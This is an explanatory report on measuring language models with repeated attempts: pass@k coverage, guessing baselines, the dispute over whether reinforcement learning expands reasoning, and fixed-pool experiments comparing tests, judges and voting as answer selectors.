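FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the current version has 43 problems, two of them public. In September 2026, Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated because AI had solved every problem in it. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, explains that Epoch AI counted a problem as solved if any model had ever solved it in any run. Astra had just solved the last outstanding problem, but in the run that gave its score, it missed one that AI had solved in another run.

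The gap between single-run and combined scores was larger in relative terms for earlier models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the original 48 problems, which solved six problems each and eight together. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% in a single run, and that ten additional runs of the standard GPT-5.4 at a high effort setting also solved 38% between them. All runs of all models up to that point had together solved 42%. A reader who saw only "38%" could not tell whether the model had solved those problems in one run or needed ten.

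First Proof (2026) reports the same result for ten research problems set by a group of mathematicians. Every problem was solved by at least one system, but the best system solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. The best system was built around Astra and cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for Astra alone.

A total across models and runs is useful for deciding whether a benchmark still contains unsolved problems, but it is a poor measure of any one model because it depends on how many runs people happened to make. This flaw is worse when people announce solutions to open problems without saying how many attempts failed. Adamczewski and Bloom argue in *FrontierMath Erdős* that such demonstrations fall short of a systematic study. They gave every AI the same 68 open problems and a budget of $300 for each, and GPT-6 Astra solved two.

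Repeated runs can also help estimate where a model's coverage will stop rising. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in the easier Tiers 1–3 in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Doubling the number of runs added 5.4 points the first time but only 1.5 the last time, so Epoch AI estimated that coverage would level off below 50%. As a check, it gave GPT-5 another hundred attempts at each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, and GPT-5 solved none of them.

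This makes it unlikely that many of the unsolved problems needed only a few more tries, but 132 failures on one problem are compatible with a success rate of about 2%. Epoch AI gives the example of a solution with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would complete all ten steps in one of every 1,024 attempts on average, and would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Epoch AI would still count such a problem as within reach.

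Some of the unsolved problems may also have had faulty answer keys. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems at the time and allowed for 10% in its estimate. An audit in June 2026 led it to address errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Not every error would have caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, but there were probably fewer true generation failures than there appeared to be in 2025.

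Most FrontierMath answers are large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are not much of a concern. But a model can still reach a correct answer without the intended reasoning, and the answer alone would not reveal this. GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have solved one Tier 4 problem with the help of a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier AI attempts had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

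### How much coverage guessing can reach

Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, tested whether the gains that Brown and colleagues reported on MATH could come from lucky guesses. Many competition problems have small whole numbers as answers, and some answers are much more common than others. Yona and colleagues ranked the answers in the benchmark's training set by frequency. Their guessing baseline submits the $k$ most common answers for every problem, without reading it.

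This baseline beat every Pythia model and came surprisingly close to much better models. With 1,000 attempts at each of the same 128 problems, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 97% coverage and the list alone reached 73%. Combining ten answers from the model with 990 from the list reached 91%.

To measure what the model adds, Yona and colleagues normalise its coverage by the coverage of guessing:

$$\text{normalised coverage} = \frac{C_{\text{model}} - C_{\text{guess}}}{1 - C_{\text{guess}}}$$

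The result is the share of the problems missed by guessing that the model makes up for. It is zero for a model that does no better than the list and one for a model that solves everything. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct it is

$$\frac{0.97 - 0.73}{1 - 0.73} = \frac{0.24}{0.27} \approx 0.89$$

and for the mixture it is $0.18/0.27$, or about 0.67. For Pythia-160M it is negative. The model's coverage was 57% after 10,000 attempts and can't have been higher after 1,000, so its normalised coverage at 1,000 was at most $-0.16/0.27$, or about −0.59. Its rise from 0.27% to 57% is therefore no evidence of a hidden talent for mathematics.

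The models' reasoning supports the same conclusion. Yona and colleagues read ten solutions in which Pythia-12B, the best of the models that did worse than the baseline, had reached a correct answer. The reasoning was wrong in nine of them. In one, about two cyclists riding towards each other, the model derived the equation $10 = 4x$ and concluded that $x = 5$, which happened to match the key. Brown and colleagues found mostly sound reasoning, but they had read a stronger model's solutions to easier problems, so both findings can be right.

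Yona and colleagues suggest that a model either knows an answer or can do little better than guess. Their mixture result doesn't quite establish this for strong models. It shows that guessing could have supplied most of the correct answers that Llama found after its first ten attempts, but Llama may still have reasoned its way to answers that were also easy to guess. The comparison also puts the model at a disadvantage, because the list contains 1,000 different answers, while 1,000 samples from a model contain many repeats. Normalised coverage is better understood as the part of the coverage that guessing can't explain than as the part that came from reasoning.

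The strength of the baseline depends on the kind of question. Yona and colleagues also tested factual questions about people, places and other entities, using a list of the most common answers for each type of question. With enough attempts, the list again beat the stronger models they tested, because some types of question had few possible answers and were very hard for the models. For questions with long or free-form answers, there may be no obvious list, although someone asked which land mammal has the longest tail could still name every land mammal they know.

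One response is to keep $k$ small. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values between 2 and 32, arguing that larger ones reward repeated guessing. But a fixed limit is crude because the chance of guessing correctly varies by benchmark. With four answer options, 32 random guesses will almost always include the right one, but even 1,000 guesses at a FrontierMath problem will almost always miss. Calculating each benchmark's guessing baseline handles both cases.

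### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Coverage became the main evidence in a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a method AI companies use to train models to reason. In RLVR, the trainer samples a group of answers to a question, checks them against a key, and adjusts the model to make the correct ones more probable. This usually raises pass@1 substantially. The dispute is over whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model (the model before RLVR) couldn't, or whether it only gives correct answers more often on problems the base model already solved occasionally.

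In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared the coverage of base and trained models as the number of attempts grew. The trained models were ahead at one attempt, but the base models' coverage rose faster and eventually overtook theirs. Yue and colleagues concluded that the correct lines of reasoning were already present in the base model, and that RLVR made them easier to sample but caused some others to be lost.

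A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Then pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, while pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 50%.

It is also plausible that RLVR would have trouble adding new solutions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, the trainer has no success to reinforce. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) accordingly treats coverage as a measure of what a model could learn from such training, and repeated failure over a very large number of samples as a sign that the problem is beyond the model's reasoning. The guessing results weaken the case for using coverage this way, since a base model can have high coverage without sound reasoning.

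### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that guesses account for much of the base models' apparent advantage. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the written reasoning are correct. (CoT stands for "chain of thought".)

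They tested it on Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with RLVR, with up to 1,024 attempts at each problem from AIME, an American mathematics contest. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the correct answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. The base model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every number of attempts. The gap was largest on the 2025 contest, which took place after the base model's training data ended.

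The result depends on the judge, a separate language model with 8 billion parameters that checked each solution several times. Wen and colleagues reported results under three rules, which required at least one check, a majority, or all of them to approve the reasoning. Approving bad reasoning would mostly help the base model, which produces more of it, so this error can't easily explain the trained model's lead. The lead could, however, come from the judge rejecting sound reasoning by the base model. Wen and colleagues looked for this by reading cases where a model had occasionally reached the right answer but the judge had rejected all the reasoning, and they agreed with the rejections. That was the right check to make, although the judge could still reject sound reasoning more often when it is written in one model's style than in the other's.

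The advantage did not appear on every benchmark. On two easier mathematics benchmarks, the base model also reached most answers by sound reasoning when it had enough attempts. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems, the trained model did no better than the base model, perhaps because the trained model was trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

For programming, Wen and colleagues used ordinary pass@k, since a program that runs correctly is hard to guess. AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of the model it was trained from on most versions of the LiveCodeBench benchmark at up to 1,024 attempts. This result is harder to dismiss than the AIME result because it doesn't depend on a judge. But the starting model had already learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, so the comparison doesn't show what RLVR would add to an ordinary base model.

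### Requiring a share of correct answers

In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) account for guessing without examining the model's reasoning. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems on which the model's success rate is at least $\tau$. In the divisor example, two of eight answers were correct, so the question would count towards Cover@0.2 but not Cover@0.8.

They illustrate the difference with two imaginary models. Model A has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while Model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With more attempts, Model A's coverage approaches 100% while Model B's stays at 50%. But on Cover@0.8, Model A scores zero and Model B scores 50%.

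Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\; d\tau$$

When $k = 1$, every threshold has equal weight. As $k$ grows, the weight shifts to thresholds closer to zero. At $k = 1000$, 95% of it falls on thresholds below 0.3%, so pass@1000 is mostly a count of the problems that the model solves at least a few times in a thousand.

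In one of their tests, on probability problems, the test set contained only 30 different answers. The base model reached 100% coverage after about 8,000 attempts, but far fewer problems met even a modest threshold of 20%. They also averaged results over five mathematics tasks that were harder than or different from the training problems. Here the base model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the other three are versions of it trained with different reinforcement learning algorithms:

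| Model | pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| GSPO | 18.0% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

GRPO and GSPO have almost the same pass@1, but GRPO solves more problems occasionally and GSPO solves more reliably. The base model solves hardly any problems reliably.

An older measure, G-Pass@k, also requires a share of correct answers, but within a group of $k$ sampled attempts. It is the probability that at least a proportion $\tau$ of them are correct. If four answers are drawn from the eight in the divisor pool, the chance that at least two are correct is 15/70, or 21%, while pass@4 is 79%. G-Pass@k was first used mainly with thresholds of 50% and above to measure how stable a model is, while Dragoi and colleagues also use low thresholds to measure how many problems a model can solve at all.

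A threshold is useful only if it is higher than the success rate of guessing. With 30 equally likely answers, a random guess is right 3.3% of the time, so Cover@0.02 would not exclude guessing. But a high threshold discards sound solutions that the model rarely finds. Cover@τ therefore measures reliability well, but it can't tell a rare insight from a lucky guess. Telling them apart requires grading the reasoning or using problems that are hard to guess.

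### The dispute in 2026

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, questions whether many of the published crossings were real. The usual error bars can't establish a crossing because the estimates at different values of $k$ aren't independent. Yang calculates a single confidence band for the difference between the two models over the whole range of $k$, and counts a crossing only if the trained model is clearly ahead at some smaller $k$ and clearly behind at some larger one.

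Yang applied this test to nine publicly available trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. Only one passed, and only narrowly, and none passed after a correction for the number of tests. The crossings may still exist, but the data were too noisy to establish them. Adding problems would help much more than adding attempts, as with estimates of mean accuracy.

The limit on answer length also changed the result, because a short limit hid some of what one base model could do. Graders mark an answer wrong if it reaches the limit before it is complete, and base models tend to write longer answers. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the base model ran out of space in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for the version after RLVR, and the curves did not cross. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, those figures fell to 5.6% and 0.4%, and the crossing was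 statistically clear.

Access to tools can matter even more. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) measured how coverage changed with the number of attempts and the number of tool uses allowed. On questions that required a comparison, a base model's coverage at the largest number of attempts was 6% without the tool and 84% with a single use of it. A claim that an answer is out of a model's reach therefore needs to include the number of attempts, the length limit and the tools available.

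With the longer limit, Yang ran a cleaner comparison on 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with the training data of one of the main models. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model between about 10 and 60 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss at up to 128 attempts. So the effect Yue and colleagues described occurs in some models but not all.

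Yang also found that the loss was concentrated in a small group of problems. The base model solved each of two 2024 AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Most of the hard problems became easier, but on 2–3% of the problems the base model had solved, the trained model kept returning the same wrong answer. It still failed on most of these when Yang gave it up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning to continue from. An evaluator who tested only the trained model would record a generation failure on these problems, even though the model could solve them before training.

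*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation for this. On some problems the base model rarely gives the right answer. If it is right in 1% of attempts and the trainer samples answers in groups of eight, 92% of the groups will contain no correct answer. The model may settle on a wrong approach before the trainer samples a correct one to reward.

Researchers still draw different conclusions from similar figures. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tracked a one-billion-parameter model as it trained on school arithmetic. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its coverage at 256 attempts from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge before training. The high starting coverage fits that view, but it leaves little room for new abilities to show, and short numerical answers are easy to guess.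 The rise in coverage is also the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) does report a crossing. Qwen3-14B's pass@1 rose by 2.1 points after RLVR, while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. If the benchmark had 30 problems, as an AIME set does, that fall would amount to one problem.

The strongest evidence that training can reduce coverage comes from Yang's controlled experiment. Yang used reinforcement learning to train four versions of a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, then compared them with the base model on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A version trained with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example solutions, stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts. Further training therefore doesn't have to narrow the range of problems a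 model can solve, though reinforcement learning did so here. As Wen and colleagues point out, the cost of such training has kept most of this research to models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear how far the result applies to the much larger models that leading companies train.

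## Experiments that compare ways of choosing from the same answers

When two systems each sample their own answers and one scores higher, it may have produced better answers or chosen better among them. A fixed-pool experiment separates these explanations. The researcher samples one pool of answers per question, gives the same pools to every selector, and uses the key only afterwards, to grade the candidates and each selector's choices. No selector can score above the pool's coverage. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) points out that this holds even if the candidates aren't independent.

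Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, uses this design to work out where a selector's gains and losses come from. The reference is usually the first sample, which is what the user would get without a selector. A question is recoverable if the reference is wrong but another answer in the pool is right. The selector's gain over the reference is then

$$\text{gain} = P(R \wedge D)\,q - P(C \wedge D)\,h$$

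$R$ means that the question is recoverable, $C$ that the reference is already correct, and $D$ that the selector has usable evidence, such as tests that run or a verdict the program can read. Selection quality, $q$, is how often the selector returns a correct answer when the question is recoverable and the selector has evidence. Harm, $h$, is how often the selector replaces a correct reference with a wrong answer when it has evidence. Hu calls $P(R)$ the recoverable mass and $P(D)$ the signal's coverage, which is unrelated to the coverage measured by pass@k. Questions with no correct candidate don't appear in the formula, because every selector gets them wrong.

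### Tests and judges on the same programs

Hu's main experiment used programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, wrote five programs per task in each of three rounds. This gave 2,888 pools of five programs on which every selector could be compared. The first program was correct in 72.33% of pools. In another 11.74%, the first was wrong but at least one of the other four was correct, and in 15.93% all five were wrong. So in about 42% of the pools where the first program was wrong, a selector could have chosen a correct one.

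Hu compared four selectors. One ran the public tests that come with each task, and another ran tests written by a model. The other two were language models that read the programs and picked one. One of these judges was from the same family as the model that wrote the programs, and the other was smaller and from a different family.

| Selector | Wrong first samples fixed (of 339 recoverable) | Correct first samples spoiled (of 2,089) | Net gain |
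|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests | 235 | 0 | +8.14 points |
| Same-family judge | 199 | 98 | +3.50 points |
| Generated tests | 80 | 2 | +2.70 points |
| Smaller judge from another family | 175 | 118 | +1.97 points |

(One of the 80 fixes comes from a pool with inconsistent grading records.)

The public tests did best by a wide margin, but they may have had an unfair advantage because some may also have been official tests, which decided whether a program was correct. Hu checked only 50 tasks for this overlap. Every correct program passes a shared test by definition, so that test gives the selector no reason to reject a correct first sample. Hu therefore treats the result as an upper bound rather than as the performance of a deployable selector.

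The same-family judge and the generated tests have similar net gains, but the judge fixed more than twice as many failures and also spoiled 98 correct answers. The generated tests rarely changed the answer. A model had written tests for 77% of the pools, but a program passed them in only 36%, and otherwise the system returned the first sample. Only 16% of pools had no correct program, so the tests must have rejected correct programs quite often. Hu confirmed this by comparing each test verdict with the official grade. The generated tests' verdicts matched the grade for 53% of programs, compared with 93% for the public tests.

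Hu predicted before the experiment that generated tests would beat model judges. The tests beat the smaller judge, but the same-family judge scored 0.80 points higher than the tests, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A developer's choice between the two depends partly on how harmful it is to replace a correct first answer with a wrong one. If users already rely on the first sample being right, 98 new errors may matter more than 199 corrections.

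### When a judge does more harm than good

GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. With the same model and again five samples per question, the first answer was correct in 283 of 594 pools. All five answers were the same letter in 88% of pools. Only 18 pools (3.03%) were recoverable, so a perfect selector could have added about three percentage points. Both judges lowered accuracy. The same-family judge fixed five answers and spoiled 15, a net loss of 1.68 points, and the smaller judge fixed six and spoiled 20.

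On GPQA-Diamond, the same-family judge spoiled 5.3% of correct first answers, only slightly more than the 4.7% on the programming tasks. But a judge improves the score only if $q/h$ is greater than the ratio of correct first answers to recoverable ones. On LiveCodeBench that ratio was about 6, and the judge was 12.5 times as likely to fix a recoverable answer as to spoil a correct one. On GPQA-Diamond the ratio was about 16, and the judge was only 5 times as likely. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because the counts are small and the three rounds used the same questions, but it is much clearer that there was little to gain.

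Judges also did badly on difficult problems from MATH, where voting is also possible. The same-family judge scored 3.2 points lower than an ordinary vote, and the smaller judge scored 1.9 points lower. The best selector was a vote that grouped mathematically equal answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5, before counting them, and it beat the ordinary vote by 4.67 points. Some of the ordinary vote's selection failures therefore came from counting the same answer written in two ways as two answers, a problem unrelated to the model's mathematical ability.

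### Errors that more computation leaves in place

A judge's scores vary from run to run, so one remedy is to have it score each answer many times and average the scores. Buvanesh and colleagues tested how much this helps. Two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B, each wrote 128 answers to every question in sets of mathematics, programming and puzzle problems, then scored their own answers.

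The measure is the ranking error. For a pool with correct answers $\mathcal{C}^+$ and wrong answers $\mathcal{C}^-$, it is the share of wrong–correct pairs in which the wrong answer scores at least as high as the correct one:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}^+|\,|\mathcal{C}^-|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{C}^-}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{C}^+}\mathbb{1}\left[s_i \ge s_j\right]$$

Let $p$ be the probability that the judge gets a particular pair the wrong way round. The expected error on that pair is $p$, which splits into two parts:

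$$p = \underbrace{p^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

The variance is large when the judge's ordering of the answers keeps changing and zero when it is always the same. The bias is large when the judge consistently ranks the wrong answer higher.

Suppose a pool has four such pairs. The judge gets each of the first three wrong 40% of the time and the fourth wrong 80% of the time. The ranking error is 50%, made up of 28 points of squared bias and 22 points of variance. Now suppose the judge scores every answer many times and the system uses the averages. If the averages favour whichever answer the judge usually favours, the first three pairs come out right every time and the fourth comes out wrong every time. The remaining error of 25% is all bias, so further scoring can't reduce it.

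Roughly the same thing happened in the experiments. As Buvanesh and colleagues added rounds of scoring, the variance kept falling, while the bias fell a little and then levelled off. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error, and they estimate that it would reach 91% to 99% with unlimited rounds.

Presenting the answers to the judge differently helped more than repeating the same evaluation. SCORPIO shuffles the pool into random groups of four, has the judge score each group together, and averages the scores over several shuffles. It beat the best earlier method by 2 to 7 points on the mathematics and puzzle problems, but its accuracy levelled off 14.3 points below pass@128 on average. Some of that gap may be answers that were correct by luck, which a careful judge would not favour. But the gap also appeared in programming, where lucky answers are rare.

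One HMMT problem illustrates a persistent bias. The task is to find the smallest possible value of $xyz$, given three equations in the positive numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$. The equations allow two values of the product, 576 and 1/576. Of GPT-OSS-20B's 128 answers, 45 gave the correct 1/576 and 67 gave 576, because the working had assumed that all three numbers were greater than one. When the model scored one of these wrong solutions by itself, it gave the solution 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 trials. When the same solution was in a random group of four, the model gave it a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 trials. In one of those groups, a solution that reached 1/576 prompted the model to check the assumption. The model could evidently recognise the mistake, but it almost never did so when it saw the wrong solution alone. Larger groups aren't always better, though, as the bias on programming problems increased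 when the model scored eight answers at a time.

A different judge can also help. When GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen3.5-4B's answers to the programming problems in place of Qwen3.5-4B itself, the ranking error fell from 0.23 to 0.13 and accuracy rose from 57.0% to 71.6%. GPT-OSS-20B is the more capable model, so it may have done better by solving some of the problems itself. There is better evidence for the weaker claim that models have different blind spots. Gemma-4-E4B had about the same bias as Qwen3.5-4B when judging these answers, but the two disagreed on 13.9% of pairs, and each was right on about half of those pairs.

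Stronger models have the same problem. Buvanesh and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro make eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and choose among them. Its accuracy levelled off about nine points below pass@8. The model compared summaries of its attempts, and some summaries may have left out details it needed to choose correctly.

### Judges that look accurate overall

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over a large set of answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows that this correlation can be a poor measure of how well the judge selects. If a judge gives all four answers to an easy question 90 and all four answers to a hard one 40, and the reference scores follow roughly the same pattern, the correlation will be high even though the judge's scores don't help choose among the four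 answers to either question.

Landesberg tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' replies. Each prompt had four replies. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Most of the variation in scores, 74% for the judge and 81% for the reference, was between prompts.

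To measure what this means for selection, Landesberg uses recovery, the gain over a random pick as a share of the gain that a perfect selector would make:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{selector} - \text{random pick}}{\text{oracle} - \text{random pick}}$$

GPT-5 recovered 21.0% of the oracle gap and picked the best of the four replies 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. On LiveCodeBench, Hu's same-family judge recovered 30% of the oracle gap, and the public tests recovered 69%.

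Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and two replies to the same prompt had equal scores two-thirds of the time. When Landesberg showed it two replies and asked which was better, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% of pairs, and recovery in choosing between two replies rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. On pairs where the scores had tied but the reference had a preference, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so the judge could often tell apart replies it had scored equally. But judges did worse with direct comparison than with ordinary scores when they had to compare all pairs among four replies on a fixed budget.

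The choice of candidates can also make a judge look better than it is. Adding a deliberately unhelpful reply to each prompt's candidates raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, but the judge was no better at choosing between good replies. This supports auditing selectors on answers the system actually produces. In a small trial of that kind, with several replies from one model to each of 24 prompts, the overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was only 2.2%.

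These results are less firm than Hu's because open-ended replies, like research ideas, have no exact answer key. The reference scores only estimate quality, and noise in them lowers the measured recovery. But that noise doesn't explain why the same judge did much better when it compared two replies directly.

### Combining many weak judges

Saad-Falcon and colleagues got much closer to the ceiling by combining 33 judges and reward models (models trained to score answers). Their system, Weaver, gives more weight to the more accurate ones. It estimates their accuracy almost without a key, using the fact that accurate judges agree with one another more often. If two judges make independent mistakes and each is right 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of answers. If each is right only 60% of the time, they agree on 52%. Weaver estimates each judge's accuracy from the agreement rates for many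 pairs of judges and a rough estimate of how many answers are correct, which it gets from a key for about 1% of the questions.

Llama 3.3 70B Instruct wrote 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First sample | 68.4% |
| Llama checks its own answers | 66.9% |
| Unweighted average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
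| Vote | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Oracle selection | 91.9% |

Weaver recovered 82% of the gap between the first sample and the oracle. A simple average of ten reward models recovered almost none of it, so the weighting or the choice of judges matters a lot.

This seems to conflict with the stubborn biases that Buvanesh and colleagues found, but they studied models judging alone. Thirty-three judges can correct one another if they have different blind spots. Weaver assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent, given whether the answer is correct. A persuasive wrong answer that fools most judges breaks this assumption, and Weaver would then treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also explored fitting Weaver separately to easy and hard questions, sorted by the ratio of correct to incorrect answers. That ratio comes from the answer key, so a deployed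 system would have to estimate it some other way.

The judges' own knowledge may explain part of the gain too. They are called "weak" only because they are imperfect, and some are as large as the model that wrote the answers. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used one model's verdicts to filter another model's answers to school-level word problems. With one way of asking for verdicts, a model with half a billion parameters gained 3.4 points from filtering its own answers and 24.9 points when a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family filtered them. When the small model filtered the large model's answers, the large model's score fell by 4.1 points. A strong judge's success is therefore good evidence that the pool held correct answers, but poor evidence that the model that wrote them could have picked them out.

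(Confusingly, Song and colleagues call the gain from filtering the "generation-verification gap", so for them a larger gap is better, while for Saad-Falcon and colleagues a smaller one is.)

Weaver's results on GPQA-Diamond also differ sharply from Hu's. Llama's first answer was right 42.9% of the time, and at least one of its 100 answers was right 81.0% of the time, a gap of 38 points compared with Hu's three. The models and the number of samples both differ, and because each question has only four options, part of the 81.0% probably comes from guessing. Guessing can't account for Weaver's score of 72.1%, because for nearly all the questions Weaver had to choose one answer without seeing the key. But choosing from a pool that contains most of the options is close to answering the question from scratch, so this score may reflect the judges' ability to answer science questions more than Llama's.

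### A system with little left to select

Sometimes the selector is already good enough. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) describes a system for solving puzzles that show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Five agents running on the model DeepSeek V3.2 described patterns in the examples. Five more agents read those descriptions, and each wrote a program for the rule. The system ran the programs on the example pairs, ranked them by how many pairs they reproduced, and submitted two different answers.

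The system solved 57.5% of 400 puzzles. Moghe and Chin put this at about 95% of the ceiling, which is the share of puzzles where at least one of the five programs was correct, so the ceiling must have been about 60.5%. The system missed a correct program on about 3% of the puzzles, and about 39% or 40% had no correct program to choose. More than nine in ten of its failures were therefore failures to generate a correct program.

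The 95% figure is easy to misread because it is a share of the ceiling, not of the gap between a random program and the ceiling. On LiveCodeBench, the first sample reached 86% of the ceiling with no selector, and the public tests reached about 96% while recovering only 69% of the gap. Moghe and Chin's selector recovered about 79% of the gap, with the help of a second submission.

They concluded that better ranking would add little and that the system needed a wider range of ideas. To test this, they built a version in which an agent whose program kept failing could request new pattern descriptions and include a note of what it had already ruled out. This version solved 67.25% of the puzzles, at about two and a half times the cost. The chance that a randomly chosen program was correct rose by 9.8 points, almost exactly as much as the final score, so the improvement came from better programs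 rather than better selection. The winning agent had requested new descriptions on 31 of the 45 puzzles that only the new version solved.

Those 45 puzzles were generation failures for the first system, but the model could solve them. The original pools were also less varied than five programs might suggest. All five agents read the same descriptions and ran at temperature 0, so they would tend to succeed or fail together. On most puzzles, either most of the programs were correct or none were. A higher temperature at this stage might have moved some puzzles from one group to the other.

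### The older audit in speech recognition

Speech recognition has an older version of the fixed-pool audit. A recogniser can list its $n$ most likely transcripts of a recording, called an n-best list, and a second program can choose among them. The standard measure is the word error rate, which is the number of missing, added and substituted words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. The oracle error is the word error rate when someone uses the reference to pick the best transcript from each list. *L2RS* (2019), which presents a method for reordering such lists, describes the oracle error as the ceiling on performance for all such methods.

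Because transcripts can be partly right, the oracle picks the candidate with the fewest errors, even when none is perfect. *Finding consensus in speech recognition* (Mangu, Brill and Stolcke, 2000) gives an example in which the speaker said "I'm doing fine". The recogniser's most probable transcript was "I do inside", which has every word wrong. Its list of ten candidates also contained "by doing fine", with one word wrong, but not the correct sentence. Under exact-match scoring, this is only a generation failure. Counting wrong words shows that it is also a selection failure, since a better choice would have removed two of the three errors. The paper's method finds the better transcript by adding up the probability of each word over all the candidates, much as a vote adds up the solutions that reach the same answer.

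The oracle error depends heavily on the length of the list. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, measured it on recorded telephone conversations. For one recogniser, the top transcript had an error rate of 5.94%. The oracle error was 4.61% with two candidates, 2.70% with ten, 1.58% with a hundred and 1.09% with a thousand. They then let the oracle combine alternatives phrase by phrase instead of choosing a whole transcript. With denser sets of alternatives and some missing vocabulary added, the error fell to 0.18%. An error that low comes in large part from the oracle's use of the reference transcript, because an oracle with enough alternatives for each phrase can assemble almost any sentence, just as a long enough list of common answers will cover most competition problems.

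The reference transcripts also contained errors. Faria and colleagues hired a linguist to correct them, and this alone cut the best recogniser's error rate from 4.39% to 2.72%. A script had expanded every contraction, for example changing "I'm" to "I am", and most of the linguist's corrections reversed this.

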